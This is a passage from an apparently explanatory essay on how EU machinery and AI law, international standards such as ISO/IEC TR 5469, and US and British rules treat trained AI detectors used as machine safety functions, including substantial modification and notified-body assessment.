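The wording supports the narrow reading. Manufacturers must consider the hazards they can foresee at the time of sale from the intended evolution of a machine's self-evolving behaviour. That evolution would happen after the sale, and a frozen model does not change. The term "self-evolving" would also add nothing to "using machine learning approaches" if it covered every trained model. Intertek refers to research and expert interpretations without naming any. It also sells AI assurance services, so it would gain from a reading that sends more products to certifiers.

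Intertek's point about unpredictability is still a good one, because nobody can check a frozen hand detector line by line either. The narrow reading also leaves Part A covering very few products. Intertek says only a small share of AI applications keep learning in use, and such learning is hard to justify in a safety function because the regulation forbids changes to settings or rules during a learning phase if they could lead to hazardous situations.

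But this is an argument for changing the list, which the law allows. The Commission may add a category to Part A if the products pose a serious risk and, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or risk assessment methods are uncertain for a new technology. Frozen detectors arguably meet both of these conditions. The Commission would also have to consider accident data. A study it commissioned has already found that national accident records are inconsistent, contain limited detail and use different reporting methods.

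Official guidance has not ended the dispute. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved the first four chapters of a guide on 5 November 2026, covering cybersecurity, seat belts, vibration and overhead power lines. The editors had not yet agreed on the chapter about AI-based safety functions. The guide will not be binding even after they agree. The notified bodies' sheets do not define "self-evolving" either.

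### When an update makes a new machine

Somebody who substantially modifies a machine takes on all the duties of its manufacturer, including the conformity assessment. A modification counts as substantial only if it meets several conditions together:

- It happens after the sale, by physical or digital means.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
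- It makes new guards or protective devices necessary that require changes to the existing safety control system, or it calls for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Suppose a factory raises the speed of its driverless vehicle from 2 to 2.5 metres per second without asking the manufacturer. With the same reaction time and braking, the distance at which the vehicle must detect a walking person grows from 7 to about 9.2 metres. If the factory has to add a longer-range scanner and adapt the safety control system to it, the change is substantial, and the factory legally becomes the manufacturer.

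The definition suits changes to hardware, where a new danger usually calls for a new guard, but it fits retraining badly. If the factory retrains the vehicle's person detector on its own images and the new version misses more people, the risk has increased and the manufacturer did not plan the change. But the obvious remedy is to train the model again or restore the old version, and neither requires a new protective device. The change might therefore not count as substantial, although it could endanger more people than the higher speed. Updates that the manufacturer planned from the start also fall outside the definition.

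### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. Wolny and colleagues explain that an AI system in a machine is high-risk if it serves as a safety component and must undergo third-party assessment. The Machinery Regulation determines whether that assessment is required. On their reading, a frozen person detector is therefore high-risk until its manufacturer can build it to a harmonised standard. Such a standard would change the detector's classification even though the model and its miss rate stayed the same.

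The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the system's life. They must identify and evaluate known and foreseeable risks, take measures against them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have duties on data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under Article 9, they must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand and suited to its purpose. A probabilistic threshold allows for some errors, which the absolute wording of the Machinery Regulation does not. However, the provider sets the threshold, and the Act does not limit how often a system may fail to detect a hand.

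In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed how these duties apply to machines by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. Only a few articles of the Act apply directly to products in Section B. The Commission must instead add the requirements for high-risk systems to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act that must apply by 2 August 2028. A delegated act is a rule that the Commission adopts under powers given by Parliament and the Council, either of which can block the rule.

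The lawmakers wanted to avoid overlaps between the two laws. EUROGIP explains that a manufacturer should in principle no longer have to assess the AI component under one law and the complete machine under the other. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery had already addressed part of this problem. In a sheet that the expert group endorsed in November 2025, it held that a machinery body could check the AI Act's requirements itself, without becoming a full notified body under that Act. The amendment's main benefit to manufacturers is therefore having fewer duplicate rules to follow, rather than fewer inspectors to deal with.

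Until harmonised standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act. A high-risk system that complies with them will be presumed to meet the machinery requirements on high-risk AI. These standards mostly cover how a company manages risk, data and quality. A manufacturer of a person detector would probably still need a notified body, because self-declaration under Part B requires standards specific to the product category.

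### Whether workers lose protection

Critics can object that the amendment replaces existing duties for machinery with a promise of later rules. The amendment also postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems in products by a year, from 2 August 2027 to the date by which the delegated act has to apply. If the Commission is late, or Parliament or the Council objects, workers will wait longer for these requirements. EUROGIP stresses that the effect depends on the content of the delegated act.

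The requirements that the Commission must carry over from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation may also leave a gap. They cover the system itself, quality management, logs, monitoring after the sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Incident reports could supply some of the accident data that researchers lack. The requirements do not include Article 26, which sets duties for organisations that use high-risk systems. It requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at the workplace. This duty would have no obvious place in the Machinery Regulation, which mostly binds the companies that make and sell machines.

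Other laws make up for part of this loss. The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work already requires employers to consult workers when they plan and introduce new technology. But a worker would still have no specific right under the AI Act to learn that a trained model decides whether the vehicle brakes.

### Assistance systems under the new definition

The amendment also redefined "safety component" in the AI Act, which affects the insurers' distinction between assistance systems and safety functions. A component now fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. The lawmakers wrote in the amendment's introduction that systems intended solely for user assistance do not count as fulfilling a safety function.

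The binding article is narrower. It exempts systems used solely for aspects of user assistance unrelated to safety, but still covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Hand detection at a saw serves only safety, and Altendorf advertises that its system helps prevent accidents. Calling the system "assistance" would therefore probably not keep it outside the AI Act's definition.

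The Machinery Regulation uses a different definition, under which a safety function serves a protective measure and its failure could increase the risk. The insurers could argue that a camera system that misses a hand does not increase the risk, because the operator then faces the same risk as at an ordinary saw with its guard, a risk the law accepts. The same cameras could then be a safety component under one law and not under the other. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems that are also relevant to machines and robots (Ahmadi and Haas, 2026), but these drafts predate the new definition.

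### What the standards committees offer

ISO/IEC TR 5469 of 2024, the most relevant document on functional safety and AI, covers three uses of AI. A trained model can carry out a safety function, as when a detector stops a robot arm. A model can also control a machine while a conventional safety function protects people from it, as with a scanner on a driverless vehicle. Finally, engineers can use AI to help develop a safety function, for example by generating test cases for a light curtain's software.

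The report then sorts applications by how closely the AI is involved in safety. The examples in the table are made up.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically | A hand detector that triggers the lowering of a saw blade |
| A2 | Works in the safety-related system but does not make its decisions | A model that diagnoses wear in a safety brake |
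| B1 | Helps only with development, but the resulting function can decide automatically | A tool that generates the program for an automatic emergency brake |
| B2 | Helps only with development, and the resulting function cannot decide automatically | A tool that helps design a diagnostic display |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A model that steers a vehicle and so influences how often the scanner has to stop it |
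| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because designers have separated the two | A model that counts finished parts |

Three technology classes describe how well engineers can check the AI. Class I covers technology, such as a short formula for stopping distance, that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. For Class II, the existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the additional methods needed. A small network with a few measured inputs might qualify if a formal proof covers its behaviour. For Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient.

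This scheme is useful for a model that steers a vehicle, because it directs attention to the scanner and to how often the model makes it intervene. It helps less with a camera that detects hands. IFA considers it impossible to prove that a trained model recognises every hand, so the detector would fall into Class III if such proof is required. Supporters of the performance-based approach would put it in Class II, with statistical tests and monitoring as the additional methods. The classes give the two sides a common vocabulary, but a tester choosing between Class II and Class III still has to decide which side is right.

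ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides guidance but sets no requirements, and following it gives no legal presumption of conformity. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can contain requirements. Wolny and colleagues noted in 2025 that the group responsible for IEC 61508 developed both documents, and that neither provides for safety cases. A manufacturer that submits a safety case to a notified body therefore cannot cite either document as a reason to accept it.

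The technical report ISO/TR 22100-5 (2021) explains how to consider machine learning in a machinery risk assessment under ISO 12100. It applies only to machines whose learning stays within specified limits, and it excludes safety systems that use AI, such as safety-related sensors. It can therefore help a designer assess a robot that learns better ways to grip castings inside a fence, but not an AI-based detector that would replace the fence.

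### The United States and Britain

American law puts the main duty on employers. Federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulations require them to protect workers from dangerous machine parts by one or more methods, such as barriers, two-hand controls and electronic safety devices. The United States has no general equivalent of the notified body for new machines. For hand-fed circular ripsaws, OSHA requires a hood over the blade, so a camera system could not replace the guard there either.

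In 1988 OSHA allowed mechanical presses to start automatically once a light curtain detected that the operator's hands had left the danger zone, but only if an independent organisation validated the installation. When OSHA reviewed the rule in 2004, no organisation had taken on this role, so the method had gone unused. Trained detectors could likewise go unused in Europe if notified bodies decline to assess them without a standard.

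In Great Britain, the Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008 put the EU's old directive into national law, so they were written without a category for self-evolving systems. Employers must also follow the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998, which put fixed guards ahead of any detector, including one that uses machine learning. They rank the measures against dangerous parts, starting with fixed guards as far as practicable, then other guards and protection devices, then aids such as push-sticks, and finally information, training and supervision.

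### How the four views fare

European rules make it easiest to rely on a conventional safeguard. If the maker of a driverless vehicle buys a laser scanner built to an established standard, it does not have to prove how often the model that steers recognises people. KAN's demand and the rule on control errors also favour conventional safeguards.

The insurers' preference for conventional technology is based more on their own principles than on the legal text. The Machinery Regulation sets an order of protective measures, but that order does not place a light curtain above a trained detector that protects equally well. For the saw, the result is still the one the insurers prefer, because a guard is compulsory.

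A manufacturer may also try to justify a black box by testing and risk management. The AI Act's duties closely resemble this approach, and nothing in the Machinery Regulation forbids it. But the manufacturer has to persuade a notified body, and no standard sets how many misses are acceptable or how many trials are needed to prove that a system stays within that limit.

The current rules least support calls for explainable or formally verified models. No provision requires a formal proof. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must, where relevant, show operators in an understandable way what they are going to do and why. A robot arm could meet this requirement by announcing its next movement, but the announcement would not help a tester find out why a detector misses bare forearms.

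When a trained detector is the only protection, the notified body therefore largely decides whether to accept it. One body could accept 3,000 varied trials without a miss, while another could demand 60,000 or refuse to assess the detector. Notified bodies already agree on some common answers in their recommendation sheets, such as how much a person may lift by hand when maintaining a machine, but their published general sheets give no figure for how often a detector may miss a hand.
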